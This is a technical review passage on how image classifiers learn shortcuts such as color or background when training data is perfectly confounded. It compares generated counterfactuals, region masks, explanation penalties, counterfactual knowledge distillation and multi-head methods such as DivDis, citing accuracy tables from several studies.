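### Why the translator changes the color

The recolorings come from StarGAN, an image translator that edits an image to fit a target class. Jung and colleagues trained it on the same confounded digits using only class labels, without specifying that color was the shortcut.

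StarGAN has a generator $G$, which makes the edits, and a discriminator, which learns to tell real images from edited ones. The discriminator also contains a classifier, $D_{cls}$, which learns the classes from real images. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a randomly chosen target class $y'$, the two classification losses are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log D_{cls}(y \mid x)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[-\log D_{cls}(y' \mid G(x,y'))\big].$$

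Training adjusts $D_{cls}$ to reduce the left-hand loss and $G$ to reduce the right-hand one. Suppose that all 3s are red and all 7s are blue. $D_{cls}$ learns that blue means 7, for the same reason an ordinary classifier would. When $G$ receives a red 3 and the target class 7, it can make $D_{cls}$ classify the image as a 7 by turning the strokes blue. The result is a blue 3, which belongs in a cell that is empty in the training data.

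A reconstruction loss also encourages $G$ to change the color and keep the digit. StarGAN translates each edited image back to its original class and compares the result with the original. A color change is easy to undo, but if $G$ had redrawn a 3 as a 7, it would have to recover the exact handwriting of the 3. Jung and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 500 for the digits.

The loss for telling real images from edited ones works against the other losses. Blue 3s never occur in the training data, so a perfect discriminator would reject all of them, and the generator would have to produce blue 7s. The method works only if the other losses outweigh this one, or if training ends before the discriminator becomes that good. Jung and colleagues trained the translator for 5,000 iterations and give no digit results for other loss weights or training lengths, so it is hard to say how sensitive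 the method is to either.

To check what the translator had learned, they trained one classifier to recognize colors and another to recognize digits, both on unconfounded data, and applied them to the translated images. The color classifier's loss for the target class quickly fell to zero, while the digit classifier's loss for the target class rose. The translated images therefore had the target's color but not its shape. Illegible strokes probably don't explain the high digit loss, because a classifier trained on illegible digits would hardly have reached 96%.

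The choice of translator matters too. StarGAN v2 replaces the original StarGAN's classifier with a discriminator that has a separate output for each class. Jung and colleagues report that the translator focused strongly on the shortcut when they put a classifier back in. This supports their explanation that the preference for color comes from the classifier.

The final classifier trains on each original digit and a translated copy, both with the original label. The target class is random, so one translated copy in ten keeps its color. If the translator works perfectly, color matches the label in all of the originals and 10% of the copies, or 55% overall. The share of counterexamples therefore rises from zero to 45%, nine times the share in the most favorable row of the table.

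The method also uses a contrastive loss, which compares the network's internal representations of all the images in a batch and is small when an original and its recolored copy are more similar to each other than to the rest. The pair shares a digit but usually not a color, so the loss discourages the network from representing color. Jung and colleagues tested the translated images and the contrastive loss separately only on small, artificially corrupted photographs. There, the translated images accounted for about two thirds of the gain, and the whole method helped far less than it did on digits.

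### When the digit is easier to learn than the color

This method reaches 96% using only labels, but labels alone cannot determine which feature is the core one, so the method also relies on an assumption. Jung and colleagues restrict it to shortcuts that are easier to perceive than the core feature, and they expect the translator and an ordinary classifier to prefer the same feature because both learn from the same data with similar networks.

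The method depends heavily on the assumption that color is the shortcut. Suppose someone instead wants to classify the images by color, and the digit is the shortcut. If digit and color always agree, the training images and labels are the same as before, so the translator would again change the colors and the classifier would again learn to ignore them. It would then be wrong on about nine in ten test images, although Nam and colleagues found that ordinary training handles this task almost perfectly when 1% of the images are counterexamples.

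If the core feature is easier to learn, the translator changes that feature and leaves the shortcut unchanged. For example, in the two-feature classifier, let the core feature be $3y$ and the shortcut $y$, so that an example with label +1 is (3, 1). As before, when the core feature is stronger, ordinary training classifies flipped examples correctly without any help.

A translator that changes the easier feature turns (3, 1) into (−3, 1) and keeps the label +1. Together, the original and the copy push the weights along (3, 1) + (−3, 1) = (0, 2). The classifier now uses only the shortcut and gets every flipped example wrong. With real digits, this would be like redrawing a red 3 as a red 7 and still labeling it 3, which trains the network to predict 3 whenever the digit is red. The method is therefore most useful where ordinary training fails, and it can cause errors in a classifier that ordinary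 training would have gotten right.

A person can guard against this by looking at the translated images. If the 3s have changed color but kept their shape, the edits are suitable for classifying digits. This check takes a few minutes, much less time than drawing masks, but it requires someone who knows which feature should decide the label.

### Generators with the structure built in

Sauer and Geiger put the knowledge into the design of the generator. They assume that an image consists of a shape $m$, a foreground $f$ and a background $b$, combined by a fixed formula:

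$$x = m \odot f + (1-m)\odot b.$$

Here $m$ is close to 1 on the strokes and close to 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A separate network generates each part from random noise and a class label. The foreground and background networks each contain a layer that cuts its input into patches and shuffles them. This makes it hard for these networks to generate the shape of a digit.

During training, all three networks receive the same label, so the generator is trained only on the usual pairs of digit and color. Afterward, each network receives its own random label. For example, the shape network might get 3, the foreground network 7 and the background network 0. The result is a 3 in the color of the 7s on the background of the 0s. Its label is 3, because Sauer and Geiger decided in advance that shape is the core feature.

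A general-purpose generator does not separate color from shape. The researchers trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds them, on digits with colored strokes. Changing any one of those numbers changed both the color and the shape. They point out that the VAE cannot produce a green zero if all the zeros in training are red.

Mao and colleagues also started from a VAE, but theirs takes the digit's label as an input. They found the two directions in which its internal representation varied most, and shifted the representation along them by random amounts that did not depend on the digit. This produced new background colors, including some absent from the training data. They then trained a classifier on these images alone.

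As a useful control, both papers add or substitute generated images that keep the original pairing of digit and color. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Generated images, same pairing | Generated images, new pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauer and Geiger, colored strokes | 35.9 | 40.7 | 95.1 |
| Sauer and Geiger, colored strokes and background | 10.3 | 10.8 | 89.0 |
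| Sauer and Geiger, textured strokes and background | 10.1 | 10.4 | 85.7 |
| Mao and colleagues, colored background | 8.3 | 11.3 | 29.6 |

More images of the same kind hardly help, so almost all of the gain comes from the new pairings. The number of generated images still matters, since Sauer and Geiger had 50,000 real digits and found that fewer than 10,000 generated ones barely improved on ordinary training.

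Mao and colleagues' much lower score has at least two possible causes. Their directions come from the data and may change more than the background, or change it too little. The generated digits also seem to be poor. A classifier trained on them scored 58.5% on test images that kept the original colors, while ordinary training scored 99.5%. The classifier trained on generated digits with the original pairing did about as badly, at 59.9%, so the recoloring does not explain most of that loss.

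Sauer and Geiger's baseline accuracy for colored strokes is 35.9%, well above the 12.5% that Jung and colleagues report, though both training sets have one color per digit and no counterexamples. One network is convolutional and the other is fully connected, and the colors also differ, but neither paper isolates the cause of the gap. The two methods reach almost the same accuracy on these digits, 95.1% and 96.2%, but use very different amounts of built-in knowledge.

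### Choosing among the separated features

A generator can separate shape from color without determining which should decide the label. To explore this, Sauer and Geiger trained three classifiers on generated images, one using only shape, one only stroke color and one only background color. They tested the classifiers in environments where the colors matched the digit 90%, 95% or 100% of the time.

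| Colors match the digit | Shape classifier | Stroke-color classifier | Background-color classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.1 | 58.7 | 82.5 |
| 95% | 85.1 | 62.7 | 88.0 |
| 100% | 85.1 | 65.1 | 90.2 |

Only the shape classifier has the same accuracy in every environment. If the core feature is the stable one, as IRM assumes, then shape is the core feature. But this comparison needs environments that contain counterexamples. With the bottom row alone, only accuracy would distinguish shape from color, and the most accurate classifier uses the background.

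Ilse and colleagues used differences between environments to choose among simple image edits, such as hue changes, rotations and flips. For each edit, they trained a network to predict which environment an edited image came from, and selected the edits that made this hardest. On the IRM version of the digits, they selected hue changes and shifts in position. Training with these two edits raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 74.1%, just below 75%, the most a rule based on shape can score given the reversed labels. Training with all ten edits gave 65.4%, which they attribute to combinations of edits that damage the digit.

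This selection would not work under perfect confounding. If color matches the label in every image of both environments, the environments look the same, so no edit makes them harder to distinguish. A person who already knows that color is irrelevant could still choose the hue edit by hand, and it would fill the empty cells with almost no work. Jung and colleagues left color changes out of their standard image edits, so their 96.2% result does not depend on such a choice.

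### Generators that need counterexamples

Some generators for confounded data learn from counterexamples, so their results are limited evidence about perfect confounding. In 2022, Reddy and colleagues trained a translator to change the digit and keep the color. To learn to make a 7, it needs a set of red 7s and a set of red digits that are not 7s. It can then turn a red 9 into a red 7, and later a green 9 into a green 7. Both sets exist when color matches the digit 95% of the time, but the second set is empty if every red digit is a 7.

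With 95% confounding, this translator raised accuracy from 46.4% to 65.6% on digits with colored strokes and from 43.3% to 92.4% on digits with colored strokes and backgrounds. The smaller gain on the version with fewer shortcuts is surprising, and the paper does not explain it.

Reddy and colleagues (2023) train their generators only on the counterexamples, and say that generators of this kind need unconfounded data. Their best generator is a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. They also include both standard methods for reweighting groups, which allows a direct comparison on data that contains counterexamples to reweight. The table gives test accuracy in percent at 95% confounding.

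| Method | Colored strokes | Colored strokes and background | Textured strokes and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.8 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| Training on the counterexamples alone | 64.9 | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| Extra copies of the counterexamples | 75.4 | 57.4 | 45.5 |
| Group DRO | 61.7 | 66.7 | 22.2 |
| Images from the diffusion model | 80.3 | 73.8 | 62.7 |

The counterexamples alone are nearly as useful as the whole training set. Repeating them helps on all three versions, but generating new images from them helps more, by 5 to 17 points. A network can memorize a few repeated images, and varied images make this harder. Group DRO helps a lot on one version and hurts a lot on the other two.

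Other comparisons in that paper are less reliable. Ordinary training on colored strokes scores 46.4% in the 2022 paper and 69.8% in the 2023 one, but the digit results for IRM and for Sauer and Geiger's generator are identical in both, down to the standard deviations, so they probably come from the earlier experiments. Sauer and Geiger's generator scores 42.2% on colored strokes, below ordinary training in either paper and far below the 95.1% that Sauer and Geiger report on their own digits. The added variation in thickness might have contributed, but a drop this large also suggests that the generator needs careful tuning.

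### What region masks can do about color

Whether a region mask can help depends on where the color is. Mao and colleagues color only the background of their digits, so a mask over the background would mark the shortcut and leave the strokes available. This case resembles the half-image decoys, with many informative pixels under the mask, and would probably need the same combination of a gradient penalty and worst-case perturbations.

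A background mask would fail on Sauer and Geiger's double-colored digits, because the strokes are colored too. This is a prediction, since the experiments on generators did not compare them with region masks.

Rieger and colleagues applied an explanation penalty to digits with misleading colors. They based the penalty on their rule that no single pixel should matter on its own, and did not mark a region. They report that this moved the network from color toward shape. The result supports penalties on explanations more than it supports masks, because the added information was a general statement, the same for every image, about how color and shape differ.

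A mask can still help with colored strokes if it is used as a stencil. Sauer and Geiger's formula needs a shape $m$, which their generator has to learn. On plain digits, a program could get $m$ by marking every pixel that differs from the background, then fill the strokes with a random color. This would produce the missing examples, even though the same mask is useless as a list of pixels to ignore. Someone must first decide that the color inside the mask should not matter.

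## Evidence from photographs and from medical and plant images

Generated recolorings raised accuracy from 12.5% to 96.2% on perfectly confounded digits, but the gains were much smaller when Jung and colleagues applied the same method to photographs. Region masks also help less on natural images than on the half-image decoys, and their effect is harder to measure. Few natural datasets are known to be perfectly confounded, and some test sets lack the images that would expose a shortcut.

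### Corrupted photographs and faces

Corrupted CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with ten kinds of damage such as snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression. The kind of damage correlates with the class. BFFHQ contains photographs of faces labeled young or old. Its shortcut is gender, because nearly all the young people in the training set are women and nearly all the old people are men. Jung and colleagues made perfectly confounded versions of both datasets in the same way as for the digits.

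The face test contains only young men and old women. A network that used gender alone would get every face wrong, while random guessing would score 50%. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Learning from Failure and BPA both reweight the training images, and the last column combines generated examples with Learning from Failure.

| Dataset and share of counterexamples | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | BPA | Generated examples | Generated examples and Learning from Failure |
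|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs, 0% | 16.1 | 15.9 | 17.1 | 28.4 | 29.2 |
| Corrupted photographs, 0.5% | 20.9 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 31.5 | 39.1 |
| Corrupted photographs, 5% | 41.1 | 48.5 | 34.3 | 42.8 | 52.3 |
| Faces, 0% | 37.9 | 39.7 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| Faces, 0.5% | 52.4 | 58.1 | 51.4 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

These gains can be compared with those from adding real counterexamples to ordinary training. On digits, generated examples alone did better than ordinary training with 5% real counterexamples. On the corrupted photographs, they did about as well as ordinary training with 2% real counterexamples, which scored 29.5%. On faces, they did worse than ordinary training with 0.5%.

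The face result is also ambiguous. Every test face is a counterexample, so a network that became worse at recognizing gender would move toward 50% even if it learned nothing about age. The rise from 37.9% to 48.8% therefore shows less reliance on gender, but it is weak evidence that the network learned to judge age. BPA only reweights images, yet its score is within the variation between runs. In an appendix, Jung and colleagues report that their method scores only 42.8% on faces after the last pass through the training data.

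The gains shrink partly because the core feature is harder to learn. Even with 5% real counterexamples and the best combination of methods, accuracy on the corrupted photographs was 52.3%, compared with 97.0% on digits. The edits are probably worse too. Recoloring a digit leaves its strokes intact, but turning a snowy photograph into a pixelated one requires guessing what the snow covered. On faces, the translator favored the shortcut less strongly than on digits. It added makeup, beards and thick eyebrows, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't look like real photographs.

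Better edits seem to help. With 5% counterexamples, a translator six times larger raised accuracy on the corrupted photographs from 42.8% to 47.8%. The same comparison at 0% is unreliable because its other two figures are those the main results list for 0.5%.

### Waterbirds without counterexamples

Two studies used a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Both studies gave the network the bird's location, which amounts to masking the background.

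Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used boxes around the birds in a random 1% of the training images. For those images, they computed an attribution map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer, and added a term to the loss. Their "energy" loss is

$$-\,\frac{\text{positive contributions inside the box}}{\text{positive contributions in the whole image}}.$$

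They compared the energy loss with an L1 loss that pushes the map to match the box. The L1 loss encourages the network to use the whole box evenly, including the background it contains, whereas the energy loss allows the network to use any part of the box.

The same training images can also be used to train a background classifier, because "waterbird" and "water" apply to exactly the same images. For this reversed task, Rao and colleagues guided the network toward the region outside the box. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs.

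| Guidance | Classifying birds: waterbirds on land | Classifying birds: all images | Classifying backgrounds: waterbirds on land | Classifying backgrounds: all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| L1 loss | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |
| Energy loss | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |

Guidance improved accuracy on both tasks, so the boxes helped determine which rule the network learned. But the gain for birds is smaller than it appears in the first column. Without guidance, the figures for waterbirds on land add up to 100%. This is expected if one network was used for both tasks, because each answer is right for either the bird or the background.

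An answer is right for both tasks or neither when an image's bird and background match, and right for exactly one when they don't. Half of the test images match, so the two overall accuracies should add up to the accuracy on matching images plus 50%. They add up to 148.8%, so accuracy was 98.8% on matching images, and the network classified the birds correctly in 38.6% of mismatched images. The unguided network must therefore have done worse on landbirds on water than on waterbirds on land, which Rao and colleagues report as the worst group. The energy loss raised overall accuracy by 2.5 points. If accuracy on matching images stayed about the same, accuracy on mismatched images rose by roughly 5 points, compared with 12.7 points on waterbirds on land.

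In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) replaced the boxes with text. They used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, to find the parts of each image that match the phrases "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". This gives a coarse 7×7 map, which they enlarged and used as a soft mask. Their gradient penalty is strongest where the map shows the least evidence of a bird. Nobody has to annotate individual images, and the classifier doesn't need CLIP after training.

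When the training images included no counterexamples, text guidance gave worst-group accuracy 15.2 points higher than the next-best method, a network with its own attention mechanism and no text. That network did about 7 points better than one trained with class weights, the only group weights possible in this case. Text guidance therefore did about 22 points better than reweighting. When 5% of the training images were counterexamples, it did only 2.9 points better than class weights.

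Petryk and colleagues also reversed the task, using phrases such as "a photo of a landscape" to guide the classifier toward backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy at classifying backgrounds rose from 72.9% to 80.2%. Text can therefore select either rule from the same training images, if CLIP finds the right region. In some images CLIP did not, and the classifier failed to ignore distracting features. The method also requires the shortcut and the core feature to occupy separate pixels. The researchers give an example that fails this requirement, judging a person's age when race is the shortcut.

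These gains are not directly comparable, because the networks differ and because Petryk and colleagues had balanced validation images, while Rao and colleagues had validation images as confounded as their training set. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network without counterexamples and measured 94% on gray backgrounds. Even the guided network of Rao and colleagues remained far below that figure.

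### Leaves without their background

In the plant study by Heo and colleagues, a network classifies photographs of leaves as healthy or infected with a fungal disease that causes dark spots. Earlier research had found that networks used the nutrient solution around the leaf to classify the leaves, so the masks cover the background. The researchers had no photographs from outside the laboratory, so they tested on held-out photographs from the same source, with every background pixel set to the average color of the training images.

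A constant background makes the shortcut uninformative but not misleading. A network that used only the background's color and texture would assign every test image the same label, giving 100% accuracy on one class and 0% on the other. The groups in this study are the two labels, so worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two class accuracies, and group DRO can only shift weight between healthy and infected leaves. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over three runs.

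| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.3 ± 2.5 | 54.8 ± 1.3 |
| Group DRO | 74.2 ± 5.8 | 58.0 ± 4.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.4 ± 1.3 | 68.2 ± 1.4 |
| Random noise on the background | 76.3 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 0.3 |
| Worst-case perturbation, by projected gradient descent | 79.8 ± 0.3 | 78.5 ± 0.3 |
| Gradient penalty and interval bounds | 81.7 ± 0.2 | 80.1 ± 0.3 |

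Group DRO's gain of 3.2 points is smaller than its standard deviation. The gradient penalty raised accuracy by 13.4 points on the worse class but by only 1.1 points on average. Accuracy on the two classes went from about 55% and 88% under ordinary training to about 68% and 77% with the penalty, so the penalty mostly moved errors from one class to the other. The best combination reached about 80% and 83%, so it did improve the model's ability to tell the leaves apart.

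Random noise helped more here than on the half-image decoys. Heo and colleagues suggest that the background cues are unstable, so simple changes destroy them. Perturbation training also has an advantage in this test because it prepares the network for altered backgrounds. The advantage remained when the researchers added strong noise to the test backgrounds instead of a constant color. Worst-group accuracy was then 22.0% for ordinary training, 34.8% for the gradient penalty and 50.8% for the penalty combined with projected gradient descent.

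The study shows that masks can make a network rely less on a natural background. It does not report how accurately the background alone predicts the disease, so the leaf images may not be perfectly confounded.

Ignoring the background can also lower accuracy when test photographs come from the same source as the training set. Heo and colleagues tested this on six classes from Salient-ImageNet, a collection of photographs with masks for relevant and irrelevant regions. With ordinary training, accuracy was 96.4%, and it fell to 87.5% when they added noise to the irrelevant regions. The gradient penalty did worse in both tests, scoring 88.3% and 82.2%. Adding worst-case perturbations raised these scores to 94.6% and 93.8%. Rao and colleagues also found that guiding networks toward objects in everyday photographs often lowered accuracy somewhat, because an object's surroundings remain informative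 at test time.

### Skin lesions with colored patches

In the skin-lesion images from the first section, no malignant lesion appears with a patch, so a network can treat a patch as proof that a lesion is benign. Heo and colleagues used masks over the patches and reported accuracy over three runs for each of the three groups that contain images.

| Method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Worst group |
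|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 96.5 ± 2.4 | 79.6 ± 6.6 | 55.9 ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | 72.4 ± 4.0 | 63.2 ± 14.8 | 64.1 ± 5.6 | 58.5 ± 10.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 ± 4.8 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 63.2 ± 11.3 | 60.2 ± 7.4 |
| Worst-case perturbation, by projected gradient descent | 65.4 ± 5.4 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 71.7 ± 6.7 | 64.4 ± 4.3 |
| Worst-case perturbation, by interval bounds | 68.4 ± 3.4 | 98.5 ± 1.0 | 67.7 ± 4.8 | 64.2 ± 1.2 |
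| Gradient penalty and projected gradient descent | 69.6 ± 2.8 | 98.8 ± 0.6 | 70.4 ± 4.1 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |

The last column averages the lowest accuracy from each run, so it can be lower than every group's average.

Group DRO can act on this shortcut because a network that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer does badly on benign lesions without patches. Accuracy on that group rose by 16.5 points, more than with any mask method, but accuracy on benign lesions with patches fell by 33 points. The objective does not explain this fall, since calling every patched lesion benign causes no training errors. The large standard deviation suggests that training was unstable.

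The best mask method raised worst-group accuracy by 11.6 points, with little variation between runs. But accuracy on malignant lesions fell by 9.2 points, and in cancer screening a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. The average of the accuracies on the two groups without patches shows how well each network could distinguish benign from malignant lesions. It was 67.8% for ordinary training, 68.3% for group DRO, 65.2% for the gradient penalty and 70.0% for the best combination. Most of the change in the worst group therefore came from classifying more lesions as benign.

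Friedrich and colleagues found no gain in accuracy on skin images from any of their six methods. Ordinary training scored 88.4%, the gradient penalty 88.1% and edited copies 87.5%. These results are compatible with those of Heo and colleagues, because overall accuracy can stay the same while errors move between groups. Accuracy is also a crude measure when one class is much larger than the other. In the collection that Heo and colleagues used, a model that called every lesion benign would score 89%.

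The gradient penalty changed the explanations in Friedrich and colleagues' experiments. The share of a gradient map that fell on the patch dropped from 33.2% to 16.6%, but for LIME maps it dropped only from 63.6% to 58.9%. After the correction, the maps highlighted the dark corners of some images. These corners may be another shortcut, and a mask over the patch gives no information about them.

None of these tests measures accuracy on malignant lesions with patches. Heo and colleagues drew their test images at random from the same collection, so their test set has no such lesions either. A network could classify every patched lesion as benign and still have a high worst-group accuracy.

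In another check, the patches in benign test images were painted over with the patch's mean color so that they resembled skin. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for projected gradient descent and from 98.5% to 81.6% for interval bounds. The standard deviations after the change were about 17 points. Combining interval bounds with the gradient penalty gave 82.5%. Unless the painted areas caused confusion, the networks still relied partly on the patch after training with masks.

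### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

The translator of Jung and colleagues keeps the original label on every edited image, which is wrong if the edit changed the core feature. Counterfactual knowledge distillation adds a check on each edit. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a classifier on the confounded images in the ordinary way.
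2. Take a training image and edit it until the classifier assigns it to a different class. The edits go through a generative model, which keeps the result close to a plausible image.
3. Show the original and the edited image to a teacher, who decides whether the core feature changed.
4. If the core feature changed, label the edited image with the new class. Otherwise, keep the original label.
5. Add the edited image to the training set, retrain the classifier and repeat.

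Suppose every blond person in the training set appears with a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and nobody else does. If the classifier relies on the tag, removing the tag is enough to change its answer to "not blond". The teacher finds that the hair is still blond, so the edited image is added to the training set as a blond person without a tag, a group that previously had no examples. Once the classifier relies on hair, the edits begin to change the hair. Unlike the translator of Jung and colleagues, this procedure does not assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, because the teacher decides which feature matters.

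Bender and colleagues tested the method on celebrity portraits with three artificial shortcuts for hair color: a copyright tag, a change in brightness and a change in color balance. Changes in brightness and color affect every pixel, so a region mask could not isolate them. As confounding increased, the untreated classifier's accuracy on balanced test images fell to as low as 50%, or chance level. Even at 100% confounding, the method brought accuracy much closer to the teacher network's 91%. This took up to 12 rounds of 500 edited images each, at most 6,000 in total.

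That teacher network had learned from data with all four combinations of hair color and shortcut. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with such data could train the classifier on it directly. They used the network to make large experiments repeatable. In the brightness experiment, they also had a person judge edits one at a time and a person reject whole clusters of similar edits. Both kinds of human feedback gave results similar to the network's, which is better evidence that the method could work in practice.

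*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* compares the method with group DRO and last-layer retraining on five tasks. The tasks are to judge the brightness of a small square when the background's brightness is correlated with it, recognize smiles despite a copyright tag, recognize blond hair when gender is the shortcut, detect tumors in tissue from different hospitals, and classify follicles from rat ovaries. The table gives the percent accuracy averaged over the four groups.

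| Method | Squares | Smiles | Blond hair | Tumor tissue | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Penalty on a hidden-layer direction | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

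The first four tasks use 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between label and shortcut. If this is the usual correlation coefficient and both features are balanced, about 20 of the 1,000 images are counterexamples. Counterfactual knowledge distillation beat the better of the two group methods by 33 points on squares and 23 on smiles, where the shortcut is artificial. Its lead on the other three tasks was 2 to 6 points.

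The methods also received different information. Group DRO and last-layer retraining were given correct group labels, while counterfactual knowledge distillation was given answers from a teacher network trained without the artificial correlation. The table therefore compares sources of information as well as training methods.

The researchers raised the correlation to 1.0 on squares and smiles. They report that counterfactual knowledge distillation remained effective, with very stable results on squares and somewhat less stable ones on smiles. They give no results at 1.0 for last-layer retraining or the hidden-layer penalty, because neither method applies when the minority groups are empty. These findings agree with the theory, but both shortcuts are artificial, so it remains unclear how well distillation handles a natural shortcut with no counterexamples.

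The follicle images show why such a test is hard to run on collected data. Pathologists classify a follicle by its layers of granulosa cells, but follicles with more layers also tend to be larger. Of the 1,507 images, 272 (18%) break this pattern, so there are examples of all four combinations of class and size. Bender and colleagues could not see the shortcut in a heat map of important pixels, but they could see it in edited images, because the edits made follicles larger without adding cells. A region mask could not separate size from cell layers, since both belong to the same follicle.

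The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the edits, and also on the teacher. On tumor tissue, the editing method used in the main comparison raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three alternatives gave 55.3%, 50.8% and 48.4%. On squares, two of those alternatives produced no gain. In a separate experiment on squares with a weaker correlation, a teacher that gave random labels reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so adding images without correct labels was harmful.

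### Counterfactuals labeled with the target class

In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) use edited images without a teacher. They edit each image until a first classifier assigns it to a randomly chosen target class, keeping the change small and the result plausible for that class. They then train a new classifier only on the edited images, labeling each with its target class even when that label is wrong for the original image.

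On Waterbirds, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary training. But this was the standard version of the dataset, which includes 56 waterbirds on land. The other dataset, which pairs large and small dogs with outdoor and indoor backgrounds, was not set up as a perfectly confounded test either. The experiments therefore do not show that the method works without counterexamples in the training data.

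The two-feature example gives a reason for doubt. Suppose the first classifier relies on the shortcut, and the edit flips only that feature, changing (1, 3) to (1, −3). Counterfactual knowledge distillation would keep the label +1 and push the weights along (1, −3), away from the shortcut. With the target label −1, the same image pushes them along (−1, 3), toward the shortcut and against the core feature. Real edits also change other parts of an image, and the improvement on Waterbirds shows that the method can do better than this simple case suggests. However, the first classifier is most likely to rely on the shortcut in a perfectly confounded test, and no teacher corrects the label.

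## Learning several rules and choosing between them

Masks and counterfactual examples are used to train a network to ignore particular features. Researchers can instead leave that choice until after training. They train several classifiers that fit the same confounded images by different rules, then use a little outside information to pick one. For the digits with gray squares, the aim is to train one network that uses the strokes and another that uses the shade. A single labeled 3 with the wrong shade is then enough to choose between them.

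Networks trained from different random seeds often all learn the same easy rule, so learning several rules requires pushing each classifier away from the rules the others use.

### Masking what the previous network used

Ross and colleagues do this with their gradient penalty, in a procedure they call "find-another-explanation". They train a first network without masks and compute its input gradients on the training images. They mask the positions where the gradient is at least 67% as large as its largest value, usually 2% to 5% of the positions. They train a second network with a gradient penalty on those positions, then add the positions it relies on to the mask for a third. They stop when accuracy drops or the gradient maps no longer change, and an expert chooses a network by looking at the maps.

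In the two-feature example, the first classifier has weights along (1, 3). The core feature's gradient is a third of the shortcut's, so the mask covers only the shortcut and the second classifier has to use the core feature. The next mask covers both features and leaves nothing for a third classifier. This separation depends on the mask's cutoff. If the shortcut were 1.2*y* instead of 3*y*, the core feature's gradient would be 83% of the shortcut's, so the first mask would cover both features and no later classifier could use the core feature freely.

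Results on the small color images followed the same pattern. The first network learned the corner rule, the second learned the top-row rule, and the third did no better than guessing. On the digits with gray squares, one extra round restored test accuracy to the level for plain digits, without human-made masks. But in the last round, some networks began to use the squares again. By then the masks probably covered many of the strokes too, so avoiding the squares no longer avoided the penalty.

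Ross and colleagues also joined tumor measurements to flower measurements, so that the flower's species matched the type of tumor in every row. The first network relied heavily on the flowers. In later rounds training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, so the later networks would look worse if judged by training accuracy alone.

This procedure needs no data beyond the confounded training set, but it has the same limits as region masks. For example, it cannot separate a digit's color from its shape.

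### Training heads to give different answers

Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis), the method of Lee and colleagues, compares the classifiers' answers instead of their gradients. It requires a second set of images, without labels, from the setting where the classifier will eventually work. These are the target data. For cows on grass and camels on sand, they might include some cows in a desert. The method has four steps:

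1. Build one network with several output heads. Each head is a separate final layer, and all the heads share the layers before it.
2. Train every head to label the training images correctly, and at the same time penalize statistical dependence between the heads' answers on the target images.
3. Find the target images on which the heads' answers differ most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
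4. Keep the head that gets the most of these labels right.

The loss in the second step is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of each head $f_i$ on the training images. The second is the mutual information between the answers of two heads on target images, which is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The third keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix $p(y)$. Without it, a head could label every target image a cow, because a constant answer has no mutual information with the other head's answers.

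Suppose the target images show two digits and two shades in all four combinations, equally often. If one head uses shape and the other uses shade, the four possible pairs of answers each occur 25% of the time, and the mutual information is zero. If both heads use shade, the mutual information is 1 bit, whether they always agree or always disagree. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because two heads that always give opposite answers still rely on the same feature.

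### How much information the choice takes

Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels. On images with a handwritten digit next to a photograph of a car or truck, one label was enough to identify the better head. They also prove a bound for labels on randomly chosen target images. To find the best of $N$ heads with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to label

$$m = \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

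images, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next one. A shape rule and a shade rule differ by 0.5 on balanced images, so 36 random labels would identify the better one with 95% probability.

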